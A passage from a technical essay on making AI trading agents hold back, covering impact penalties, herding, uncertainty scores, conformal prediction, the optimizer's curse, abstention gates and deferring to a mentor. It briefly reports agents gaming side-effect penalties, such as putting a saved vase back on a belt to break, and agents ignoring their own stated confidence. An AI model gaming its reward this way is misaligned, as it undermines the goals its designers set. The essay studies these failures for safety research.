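The results depend heavily on the baseline against which the agent measures change. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' puzzles, the agent removed sushi from a conveyor belt so a customer could not eat it. A market maker with this baseline would have a reason to trade against every price change since the morning, including those that reflected news.

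An agent penalized for departing from a baseline in which it never acted can also learn to undo its own useful work. In a second puzzle, the agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it fell and broke. A market maker might similarly buy from someone who urgently needed cash, then immediately sell into a falling market to cancel the effect of its purchase.

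Both teams therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoided both problems in the puzzles. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this comparison with a car on a winding road. If the agent driving the car does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Likewise, if doing nothing with the ether position leads to a liquidation that pushes the price down by 3%, the agent can push the price down by 3% itself without penalty.

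For a market maker, what counts as doing "nothing" is debatable. If it means sending no message, the existing quotes stay open, and cancelling them is an action with side effects. Suppose that cancelling would cost a seller $4,000 and that leaving the quotes open would cost the market maker $500. A penalty of more than 12.5 cents per dollar of the seller's loss would make the market maker keep quoting. But if "nothing" means having no quotes in the market, cancelling them incurs no penalty. That baseline would have treated the withdrawals of 6 May 2010 as harmless.

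The formula would also need a new term for the seller's loss. Both penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. A market maker that cancels its quotes can replace them a second later, so its options hardly change, even though someone who has to sell during that second gets a much worse price.

Setting the strength of the penalty is also difficult. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests starting with a penalty so high that the agent does almost nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes its task. This is sensible for a robot that might break vases, but dangerous for an agent that already holds a leveraged position. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the approach to language-model agents and proved a limit on their long-run rate of harmful outcomes, but the proof assumes that the fallback action is safe.

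Nobody appears to have published a test of either penalty in a real or simulated market. The nearest equivalent is a penalty on a market maker's inventory, the position it has built up by trading. In one simulated market in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this penalty reduced the standard deviation of an agent's cash flow from 8.20 to 2.81 and the average cash flow from 7.95 to 6.03. The effect was smaller when the agent could hold more, and it varied between markets, so the paper suggests adjusting the penalty to market conditions. An inventory penalty protects the agent's owner but ignores the effects on anyone else. In a crash, it gives the agent a reason to sell quickly, as the high-frequency traders did after 2:41.

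### When similar agents withdraw together

Suppose ten similar agents buy whatever investors want to sell, and an ordinary sale moves the price by 0.4%. Each agent pauses after any move larger than 0.75%. If one pauses, the other nine absorb the next sale and the price moves by about 0.44%. If five pause, the next sale moves the price by 0.8%, so the other five pause too. A test of a single agent would not reveal this, because the pause is safe whenever the other nine keep trading.

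Different thresholds would make it less likely that all ten agents stopped on the same signal, but each withdrawal would still make the next price move larger. Agents might help more by gradually reducing the amount they offered and widening their spreads instead of switching off. Sellers would get worse prices but would still have someone to sell to. The agents' owners would take some losses that a complete stop would have avoided, so a market maker that cares only about its own account has little reason to agree.

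Language-model agents could behave alike because they share a model, a news source or a popular safety instruction. It is uncertain whether they would, because even runs of the same model varied in Wang's tests. But Wang's agents sold most of their shares during the crash of early 2020. If agents holding a large part of the market's money had done the same, they would have deepened the crash.

The Bank of England is studying this risk. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the bank's tests would focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade and could amplify a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June, she warned of a possible "market meltdown" at a central banking forum in Portugal. She was concerned that agents would all respond identically to one signal, even if none acted irrationally (The Next Web, 2026). Computer Weekly quotes her as saying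 that the bank was working on simulations with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a joint project that will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. BIS announced the project on 4 June 2026 without any results.

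The published plan covers how managers divide money between investments, so the simulation could show whether they sell at the same time. To reproduce what happened to individual shares in 2010, it would also need market makers that can cancel their quotes.

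## How can an agent tell that it cannot judge a trade?

Rules for abstaining and defaults for stopping are useful only if an agent can tell when its forecasts have become unreliable. It needs an uncertainty score that rises when a forecast is likely to be badly wrong, and a cutoff above which it does not trade. Researchers have several ways to calculate such a score. Most work reasonably well on cases that resemble the past, but much less well when the market changes in a way that the agent's inputs don't show. Nearly all the evidence from trading comes from backtests, which replay a strategy on historical prices.

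### Selective prediction

Selective prediction is prediction with the option to give no answer. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, describe a system with two parts. The predictor f turns an input x into a forecast f(x). The selection function s outputs 1 if the system should use the forecast and 0 if it should abstain. Two quantities measure how well the parts work together:

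coverage = P(s(X) = 1)

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

Here Y is the true outcome and ℓ is the loss from a wrong forecast. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss in those cases. The selection function usually compares an uncertainty score with a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces coverage and, if the score is reliable, also reduces selective risk.

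Suppose an agent forecasts whether each of 1,000 contracts will pay out and gets 400 wrong, so its risk at full coverage is 40%. It then abstains on the 500 forecasts with the highest uncertainty scores, which include 250 of the errors. The remaining 500 contain 150 errors, so its selective risk is 30% at 50% coverage. Abstaining on half the forecasts at random would have left the risk at 40%. A system can look more accurate because it answers fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares abstention methods only at equal coverage.

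If the loss counts wrong forecasts, a trading agent will favour contracts priced at 97 cents, which nearly always pay out, and avoid those priced at 50 cents, which are hard to predict. Its selective risk will be very low, but it may have no edge in any of the contracts it buys. A better loss is the gap between the agent's estimated edge and the profit it made, averaged over many similar trades.

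### How to calculate an uncertainty score

One common method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their forecasts differ. Forecasts of 55%, 66% and 72% have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, while forecasts of 63%, 64% and 66% have one of about 1, so an agent would trade only on the second set. In *Trading Confidence*, Li and colleagues use a version that needs less computation. They run one neural network many times, switch off a random set of its units each time, and take the variance of the forecasts. With both methods, the forecasts can all have the same errors because they depend on the same training data. If that data came from a rising market, the forecasts may agree but be wrong in the first hour of a crash.

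Li and colleagues also measure how unfamiliar the input is. They train a network on past market data to compress and reconstruct each day's data, so it reconstructs ordinary days well and unusual ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the agent has encountered few similar days, although whatever makes the day unusual may not affect the trade.

A more direct method is to train a second model on the first model's past errors, so that it can predict how wrong a new forecast will be from information available before the forecast is made. Inácio and colleagues tested this on standard forecasting datasets, without any trading. Their error predictor used features of the recent data, such as its trend, to estimate how a forecast's error would rank among all the errors for the same time series.

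On quarterly tourism figures, one of Inácio and colleagues' forecasting models had an average error of 0.272, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the numbers. Rejecting the 40% of forecasts with the largest predicted errors cut this to 0.180, while rejecting the 40% with the largest actual errors would have cut it to 0.144. Rejecting the forecasts with the widest prediction intervals cut it only to 0.259. On monthly tourism figures, rejecting by interval width raised the error from 0.288 to 0.325, so abstaining at random would have worked better. The error predictor had an advantage because the researchers first adjusted it on earlier data from the same collection. It was less accurate without this step, and a trading agent in the first week of a new kind of market would have no such data.

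### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into an interval that contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. Suppose an agent forecasts the price of ether and has recorded its errors on 99 forecasts that it did not use for training. It sorts the errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is $30. If its next forecast is $2,004, the 90% interval runs from $1,974 to $2,034.

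The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any forecasting model, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

The basic method gives every forecast an interval of the same width, so the width cannot help the agent decide which trades to skip. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the intervals can be much less reliable for some forecasts than for others. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) built 90% intervals for a model that ranks stocks. They contained the outcome 98% of the time for the third of stocks with the lowest uncertainty scores, but only 78% of the time for the third with the highest. Scaling each interval by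 the stock's uncertainty score brought these rates to 92% and 88%.

Even a reliable interval describes the price, not the trade's edge. An agent that buys at $2,000.50 would lose about $26 at the bottom of the interval from $1,974 to $2,034. The interval is that wide because ether moves by tens of dollars for reasons no model could predict. An agent that traded only when the whole interval showed a profit would almost never trade. A more useful test is whether the interval is unusually wide for this kind of trade, since the usual width is mostly randomness.

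A change in the market breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, an interval built to contain 90% of outcomes will contain about 59%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that the standard method failed after an abrupt shift in simulated data, while several methods that give more weight to recent errors, or adjust after each miss, returned to their target coverage. These methods recover only after some misses, so an agent whose forecasts take 20 days to resolve would keep trading on the old intervals for nearly a month.

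No method can remove this problem entirely. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that a method that always gives finite intervals cannot guarantee that each one is accurate under an unknown shift. Everything the agent has seen, including the current input, could be the same whether or not the link between inputs and prices has just changed, so any finite interval might miss the new outcome. Only an interval that includes every possible price is certain to be right, and an agent that required such certainty would never trade.

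The harm a shift does is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of correct conformal predictions fell by less than 1% in the mildest case and by more than 70% in the worst. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the correlation between the strength of the signal and the damage was at most 0.19. An agent that stopped whenever it detected a shift would therefore have abandoned some models that still worked. If it had relied on its models' confidence instead, it would have kept using the ones that failed worst, because they became more confident as they became wrong.

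### Why a large edge can be a warning

A trading agent usually compares many possible trades and picks the best, and the more it compares, the better the best one looks, even if none has any true edge. Suppose it looks at 100 contracts with no true edge, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Some estimates will be too high, and the highest will on average show an edge of about 12.5 points. With 10 contracts the figure would be 7.7 points, and with 1,000 it would be 16.2.

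Economists call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse when it happens in an auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. The bidders may have guessed the value correctly on average, but the winner was whoever overestimated it most. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

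*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking candidate's estimate exceeds its true value:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are candidates, which is about 2.5 for 100. In the example h² is zero, so the whole 12.5 points is overstatement. Suppose instead that the contracts have real edges, with a standard deviation of 1 point around zero. The contract with the highest estimate will appear to have an edge of 12.8 points, but its real edge will be about 0.5, which trading costs would probably exceed. An owner could not tell the two situations apart by looking at the agent's best trade.

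The same bias affects an agent that considers a single trade and makes it only if the estimated edge is positive. Suppose the true edge is −5 points and the error again has a standard deviation of 5. The agent will make about one in six such trades, and its estimates for those will be too high by 7.6 points on average. The average error over all its forecasts, including those for trades it rejected, would show no bias.

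Ignorance makes this worse because the agent's errors are larger on contracts it knows less about. Suppose that 90 of the 100 contracts are of a familiar type, with typical errors of 2 points, and 10 are unfamiliar, with typical errors of 10. None has a true edge. The best familiar contract will appear to have an edge of about 5 points and the best unfamiliar one about 15, so the agent will nearly always choose a contract it knows little about. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate overall and passes a test on separate data, but the entire gain it predicts from its top-ranked option is illusory. That option ranks first because it lies where data are sparse and the model's error is largest.

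An agent can correct for this if it knows roughly how large its errors are for each type of trade. It multiplies each apparent edge by the variance of real edges divided by the total variance of the estimates. Some theories of bet sizing apply the same fraction to the Kelly amount. If real edges have a standard deviation of 2 points, the fraction is one half for the familiar contracts and about 4% for the unfamiliar ones. An apparent edge of 5 points on a familiar contract becomes 2.5, and an apparent edge of 15 points on an unfamiliar one becomes 0.6. With trading costs of 2 cents per contract, only the familiar trade is worth making.

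This probably partly explains why the replayed Polymarket forecasts that disagreed most with the market did worst. It also affects human approval. A customer asked to approve one trade with a 12.5-point edge doesn't see the 99 trades the agent passed over, and the size of the edge is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were.

### When to stop trusting a model

Sanderink's *When Alpha Breaks* is the most detailed test of abstention in trading among recent work. It backtests a model that ranks up to 100 AI-linked US stocks, from February 2016 to February 2025. Each month the simulated portfolio buys the ten highest-ranked stocks, sells short the ten lowest, and holds these positions for 20 trading days. Sanderink made all design choices on data up to the end of 2023 and kept the last 14 months for a final test. In those months, enthusiasm for AI changed which stocks led the market.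 The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings fell from 0.072 to 0.010.

The system decides separately which positions to trust and whether to trade at all. For the first decision, Sanderink trained a second model to predict how far each stock would finish from its predicted rank. A stock predicted to finish at the 90th percentile that finishes at the 40th has an error of 0.50. The stock's uncertainty score is its predicted error minus an estimate of the unavoidable noise. In the final test, the average error was 0.253 for the fifth of stocks with the lowest scores and 0.427 for the fifth with the highest. The score was only a rough guide to the error on individual stocks, but it remained useful after the ranking had become less accurate.

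It gave no warning that the ranking had weakened. The average uncertainty score was 0.259 during the failure of 2024 and 0.271 at other times, so the system was if anything slightly less worried when it should have been more. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, explains this with a limit that was already known in machine learning. Suppose a detector has to decide whether the market is in its old state or a new one, using only scores calculated from the model's inputs. Its accuracy, averaged over the two states, can be at most

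½ × (1 + δ)

where δ measures how different the inputs look in the two states, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the market changes how stocks respond to the same inputs, δ is zero and the detector can do no better than a coin toss, however many stocks it combines. The limit applies equally to ensembles and reconstruction errors.

Sanderink tested this on images, where it is easy to change one thing at a time. Scores pooled over 10,000 images separated good conditions from bad almost perfectly when the images were corrupted, but did exactly as well as guessing when only the correct labels changed. A new kind of market event can likewise look familiar. When an exchange freezes withdrawals, an agent that reads only prices may see nothing unusual until the selling starts.

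If the inputs do not reveal the failure, the agent has to look at outcomes. The second decision in *When Alpha Breaks* therefore depends mainly on the model's recent accuracy. A gate averages the daily correlations between predicted and actual rankings, halving each day's weight every 30 trading days and using only forecasts whose 20-day results are known. It makes smaller adjustments for changes in the inputs and for disagreement with a second ranking model. This produces a trust score from 0 to 1, and the strategy holds only cash when the score is below 0.2.

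Sanderink measured the gate by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. The gate's underlying index scored 0.72, and recent accuracy alone scored 0.715, so the other adjustments added little. A gate based on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move, scored 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. It would have stopped trading in 2019 and in much of 2023, when the VIX was high by recent standards but the ranking worked well.

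The table shows what the gate did on 2,218 days. A day counts as good if the predicted and actual rankings were positively correlated.

| Decision | Good days | Bad days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 937 | 234 | 1,171 |
| Held cash | 527 | 520 | 1,047 |

The gate abstained on 47% of days. Of the days it traded, 80% were good, compared with 66% of all days. Half of the days it skipped were also good.

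These figures may overstate how well the gate works. Each forecast covers 20 days, so neighbouring days share most of their outcome, and Sanderink's follow-up estimates that the sample is equivalent to only about 111 independent days. The paper also seems to define a good day by the accuracy figure that has just become known, which the gate's average already includes. If the calculations follow that definition, the gate is partly predicting its own input. Sanderink also reports that the gate was right in seven of eight longer periods, but one of these was 2018, when the ranking worked well yet the gate was closed on 62% of days.

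The gate was slow as well. In March 2024 the ranking had already turned clearly negative, but the gate's index was still normal. The trust score fell below the cutoff in April, and the strategy was completely out of the market by May. The follow-up paper tests a faster signal that checks each forecast after 5 trading days instead of 20. It detected failures that could be seen only from outcomes a median of 25 trading days earlier. An agent that trades contracts on tomorrow's weather gets its results much sooner, but even quick results can mislead. A gate based on recent accuracy would have let Grok 4.20 trade without restriction when its winning run on Kalshi ended.

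### Did abstaining pay?

The usual way to judge such a policy is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. *When Alpha Breaks* gives inconsistent figures for its final policy. The abstract reports 1.877 for the whole period and 0.925 for the final test, while the introduction and conclusion report 0.884 and 0.316. The paper's main comparison table supports the figures in the abstract, and the follow-up repeats them:

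| Policy | Whole period | Final 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.730 | 1.650 |
| Gate, equal positions | 1.928 | −0.322 |
| Gate, smaller positions in volatile stocks | 1.886 | 0.375 |
| The same, with a cap on uncertain positions | 1.877 | 0.925 |

The strategy did best without any gate. Comparing the gated and ungated versions directly seems fair, although Sanderink warns against it because the gated versions earn nothing on the days they sit out. Those lost earnings are the cost of the protection. Gating reduced the largest loss between March and July 2024 only from 7.4% to 6.7%. The strategy never failed badly enough in these nine years for abstention to be worth that cost. Abstention might have been worthwhile in a complete breakdown, but the backtest doesn't contain one.

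The cap reduces a position by 30% if its uncertainty score is among the highest 15% that day. It made no difference over the whole period and appears to have helped in the final test. But a Sharpe ratio calculated from 14 monthly returns has a standard error of roughly 0.9, so the ranking of policies in that column could easily be due to luck.

Sanderink chose a cap over the more obvious rule of shrinking every position in proportion to its uncertainty, because here that rule shrinks the positions that are supposed to earn the profit. A prediction that a stock will finish at the 95th percentile can be off by up to 95 points, while a prediction in the middle can be off by at most 50. The stocks with the strongest predictions therefore tend to get the highest uncertainty scores, with a typical correlation of 0.616. With a second ranking model, sizing by inverse uncertainty cut the Sharpe ratio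 from 0.622 to 0.430.

The paper reports conflicting results for a variant that corrects for this by removing the part of the uncertainty score that only reflects a strong prediction, then sizing positions by what is left. The text gives a Sharpe ratio of −0.450 in the final test and describes the variant as a failure, but the comparison table gives 0.953, slightly better than the recommended policy. This conflict makes the evidence against the corrected version unconvincing, although the geometric argument against plain inverse sizing is convincing.

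### Scores for language-model agents

A language-model agent can state how confident it is. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a test of leading models on prediction-market questions that were settled after the models' training ended. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made the problem worse. Overconfident estimates can still help an agent decide when to abstain. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence and 55% of the time when it reports 80%, its owner can set a cutoff between 80% and 90% reported confidence. But using the reported 90% to decide how much to bet would be a serious mistake.

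Models don't reliably act on their own confidence either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers to difficult exam questions and mathematics problems. The models' stated confidence still distinguished better answers from worse ones, but they failed to abstain when that would have improved their scores. This suggests that software around the agent should check its stated confidence and block trades that fall below a cutoff, although the experiment did not involve trading.

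Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026), in *FinAbstain*, propose a fuller system for forecasting share prices. Several agents separately study company filings, news and market data, and each gives probabilities for a rise, a fall or little change. The uncertainty score combines six measures:

- how much the agents disagree
- how far their sources contradict each other
- how much the answer varies when the system repeats the question
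- how relevant the retrieved documents are
- how evenly the combined forecast spreads its probabilities
- how well calibrated recent forecasts have been

Above a cutoff, the system abstains, looks for more evidence, reduces the position or asks a person. The list is sensible and includes one measure based on outcomes. But FinAbstain is only a proposal, and Torres and colleagues label all of its results as simulated. The survey nevertheless reports that abstaining raised FinAbstain's accuracy, even though that experiment has not taken place.

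*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) has several language models collect information about a stock independently, splits their reports into individual claims, and gives more weight to claims that many of the models make in similar words or with similar numbers. In a backtest on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024, this filter raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%. The largest drop from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%, so the filter seems to have made the agent take more risk. A later test made decisions day by day from 1 January to 18 February 2026, which prevented the models from knowing future prices, but the trades were simulated. Agreement is also weaker evidence when all the models have read the same news, and the filter can discard a correct report that only one of them found.

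*Trading Confidence*, also a backtest, supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' agent tended to take smaller positions when its uncertainty scores were high, but overall it sometimes took far more risk than the agent without the scores. On the Nasdaq index during the 2007–2009 recession, the ordinary agent lost 0.34% and its account never fell more than 0.60% from a peak, so it must have traded very little. The agent with uncertainty scores gained 41% but at one point was down 22%. It used the scores to make money, as its reward encouraged it to.

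### Harm that a good forecast can miss

An error predictor learns only from the errors its designer records, and in all of this work those are errors about prices, rankings or similar outcomes. None of the scores measures how a trade affects other people. Suppose an agent plans to sell a large amount of ether and correctly predicts that the sale will lower the price by 3%, which will liquidate other traders' positions. Because the agent can predict the outcome well, its uncertainty score is low and the selection function allows the order. The same agent might abstain from buying one unit of an unfamiliar coin, even though that trade could hurt only the agent's owner.

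Training a model to predict harm would require a record of how much other people lost because of each past order. Neither the agent's account records nor historical prices contain this information. An exchange could provide part of it, since it knows which positions it liquidated just after a large sale, but someone would still have to work out which of those liquidations would have happened without the sale. Researchers could estimate this by running a simulated market with and without the sale, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated traders behaved.

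## How can an agent be trained to hold back?

An uncertainty score restrains an agent only if the agent has a reason to act on it. Li and colleagues gave their agent such scores but rewarded it for profit, and it sometimes took far more risk than an agent without the scores. A designer who wants restraint can change the reward, make the agent learn more pessimistically from past data, or let it ask a person. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from quizzes, images and coding tasks, and only a little from trading.

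### A trader with a hold action

In *Agent Performing Autonomous Stock Trading under Good and Bad Situations*, Luo and Duan (2023) trained a simple reinforcement-learning trader. Each day it receives seven numbers: the price of a stock, the trader's cash, the number of shares it holds and four indicators based on recent prices. It then buys or sells up to k whole shares, or holds. The reward is the change in the account's total value by the next day, minus a fee of 0.1% of the amount traded.

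One of their training methods, deep Q-learning, uses a neural network to estimate q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the estimate moves towards what happened:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [R + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next day's state, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The trained agent chooses the action with the highest estimate.

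Holding earns exactly zero that day if the agent has no shares, but leaves it exposed to the price if it already has some. The same action therefore covers both abstaining and keeping a position.

In tests on six large US stocks, Luo and Duan's agents made about 70% to 90% a year before 2021 and 2% to 7% afterwards. Most of these stocks rose strongly in the earlier period, so an agent could have done well by buying early and rarely selling. The results don't show whether the agents learned when not to buy.

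### Why agents learn to hold badly

Daily profits contain very little information about whether a trade was a good idea. Suppose a stock's price typically changes by 2% a day and a purchase has a true edge of 0.05%. To estimate that edge with a standard error of half its size, the agent needs 6,400 days of data, or about 25 years. With less data, its estimate for buying is mostly noise. Even if there is no edge, the estimate will be above zero about half the time before fees, and the agent will buy.

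The learning rule makes this worse because it moves each estimate towards the highest estimate for the next day. The optimizer's curse usually makes that highest estimate too high, so errors spread backwards to earlier days.

Simulators add another problem when they ignore price impact, as Luo and Duan's does. The profit from a purchase is then proportional to its size, so the agent has little reason to learn that a small trade can be worth making when a large one is not.

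Disasters are also rare in training data. Suppose a strategy gains $1 on a normal day but loses $2,000 on one day in a thousand, when an exchange fails. It loses about $1 a day on average. An agent trained on 1,000 independent days has a 37% chance of never encountering a failure, in which case it will learn that the strategy always wins. Training for longer on the same 1,000 days does not help.

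### Charging for costs and large losses

Realistic trading costs discourage pointless trades, especially if the agent knows what it already owns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Development on High-Frequency Currency Data* (Rayment, 2025) describes three versions of a currency trading agent. The first paid a fixed cost per trade and needed hand-written rules to manage its trades. The second also received its current position as an input and no longer needed those rules. The third paid the actual spread between buying and selling prices. Performance improved across the versions, which suggests that some apparently reckless trading comes from missing information. An agent that cannot see its position cannot learn separate rules for opening and keeping a position.

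A designer can also penalise large losses directly. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst 5% of cases. The agent then maximises

E[R] + λ × CVaR

where E[R] is the average profit and λ sets the weight on bad outcomes. Suppose trading gains $10 on 95 days in 100 and loses $100 on the other five. The average profit is $4.50 a day and the CVaR is −$100. With λ = 0.1, trading scores 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, so the agent prefers to hold, which scores zero. With λ = 0.02, trading scores 2.5 and the agent trades.

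Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the agent more cautious about risks with known odds. It does not protect against the exchange failure if that failure is missing from the data, because even the worst 5% of days would then show a gain of $1. The designer can add simulated disasters, but has to guess what they look like and how often they happen. CVaR also covers only the agent's own account, so discouraging harm to other traders would require a separate side-effect penalty.

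### What should abstaining pay?

A more direct approach is to give abstention its own reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule of this kind for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

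p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has a 70% chance of being right, answering scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, the average is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

A reward based on trading profit already favors abstaining when the chance of a payout is too low for the price. If a contract costs 75 cents and pays either $1 or nothing, the buyer gains 25 cents or loses 75, so buying is profitable on average only if the chance of a payout is above 75%. The threshold for buying therefore equals the price. To make the agent more cautious, the designer has to require a margin above that threshold, for example by counting losses more heavily. If the contract costs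 60 cents and each loss counts one and a half times, the expected reward is 0.4p − 0.9(1 − p), where p is the chance of a payout, and the agent should buy only if p is above about 69%.

A similar rule, given as an instruction, did little to restrain the models on Kalshi. A reward during training can do more, because it depends on actual outcomes rather than the model's own estimates. A model that keeps reporting 80% for contracts that pay out 60% of the time will lose points, and should learn to lower its estimates or stop trading on them. But it learns this only for the kinds of trade that occur in training.

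*Deep Gamblers*, an earlier method, lets a model abstain by degrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat choosing among m possible answers as a bet. The model divides one unit of money among the answers and a reserve. Money on the right answer pays o times the stake, money on wrong answers is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. Training maximises the average of

log(o × b + r)

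where b is the money on the right answer and r is the reserve. With two possible answers, the best bet on the likelier one is (op − 1)/(o − 1) if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If o is 1.6 and the likelier answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model should bet 20% and keep 80% in reserve. At 62.5% or below, it should keep everything. This is Kelly's formula for a contract priced at 1/o, here 62.5 cents.

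Liu and colleagues prove that o must lie between 1 and m, because below 1 the model should never bet and above m it should never keep a reserve. After training, the owner can use the reserve as an uncertainty score and choose a cutoff. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a simple alternative, which is to accept an answer if o times the money bet on it exceeds the reserve. In the example, 1.6 × 0.2 is 0.32, less than the reserve of 0.8, so this rule rejects the answer even though a gambler would make a small bet.

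Although the method draws on gambling theory, Liu and colleagues tested it on images and on a toy problem with two overlapping clusters of points. In the toy problem, the model rejected a third cluster, absent from its training data, much sooner than a standard uncertainty measure did. That is encouraging, but the third cluster lay far from the other two, whereas a new kind of market event can look very similar to an old one.

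### Learning to expect the worst

The threshold rule depends only on p, so it treats a well-supported estimate and a guess alike. To hold back only from trades based on guesses, the agent has to lower its estimates where it has little data.

When an agent learns from recorded data, the designer can do this by replacing the reward R in the update rule with

R − λ × u(s, a)

where u(s, a) measures how uncertain the agent is about action a in state s. Suppose the agent estimates a $13 profit from buying five ether contracts, and the uncertainty is $4 in a familiar market and $10 in an unfamiliar one. With λ = 2, the purchase is worth $5 in the familiar market and −$7 in the unfamiliar one. Holding cash is worth zero in both, so the agent buys only in the familiar market. If the account already has a leveraged position, holding is uncertain too, and the penalty may favour selling. All of this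 depends on u rising when it should.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that takes pessimism much further. The agent has a list of possible models of the world and a probability for each, which it updates as evidence arrives. At every step, it keeps the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models:

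maximise over π the minimum over kept models ν of V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the agent has three models. The first, with a probability of 70%, predicts that a purchase will gain $4. The second, with 25%, predicts a gain of $1, and the third, with 5%, predicts a loss of $40. The expected gain is $1.05, so an ordinary agent buys. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models and also buys, because its worst case is a $1 gain. With β = 0.96, it has to keep all three and refuses, because its worst case is now a $40 loss. The owner chooses β, but the evidence determines which models the agent keeps, so the agent cannot drop an inconvenient model to justify a trade.

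A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can choose an action for it. The agent is more likely to defer if the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own plan would in the worst case. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as buying during a withdrawal freeze. If β, which sets the agent's pessimism, is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The designer does not have to describe the event or know that it is dangerous. The proof uses a model that matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Evidence from before the event cannot rule that model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set of models it considers and avoids the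 event. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often.

These guarantees require the true model of the world to be on the agent's list, but a list short enough for a computer to handle would almost certainly leave out the real market. The guarantees on profit and deferral also set no limit on how long the agent takes to meet them. And if the mentor buys during a freeze even once, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from doing so the next time.

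Extreme pessimism can also be harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which learning to maximise the worst possible result did more harm than good.

### Asking a person

An agent that learns alone cannot avoid every irreversible mistake. If one untried action leads to steady profits and another ruins the account, the agent cannot tell from experience which is which. A mentor can, but access to a mentor is not always enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

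Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy has to be simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation has to be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use these assumptions to design an agent that earns rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe. At each step, the agent does the following:

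1. It works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do, for example buy.
2. It searches its past requests for the most similar situation in which the mentor also bought.
3. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and records it.
4. Otherwise, it buys.

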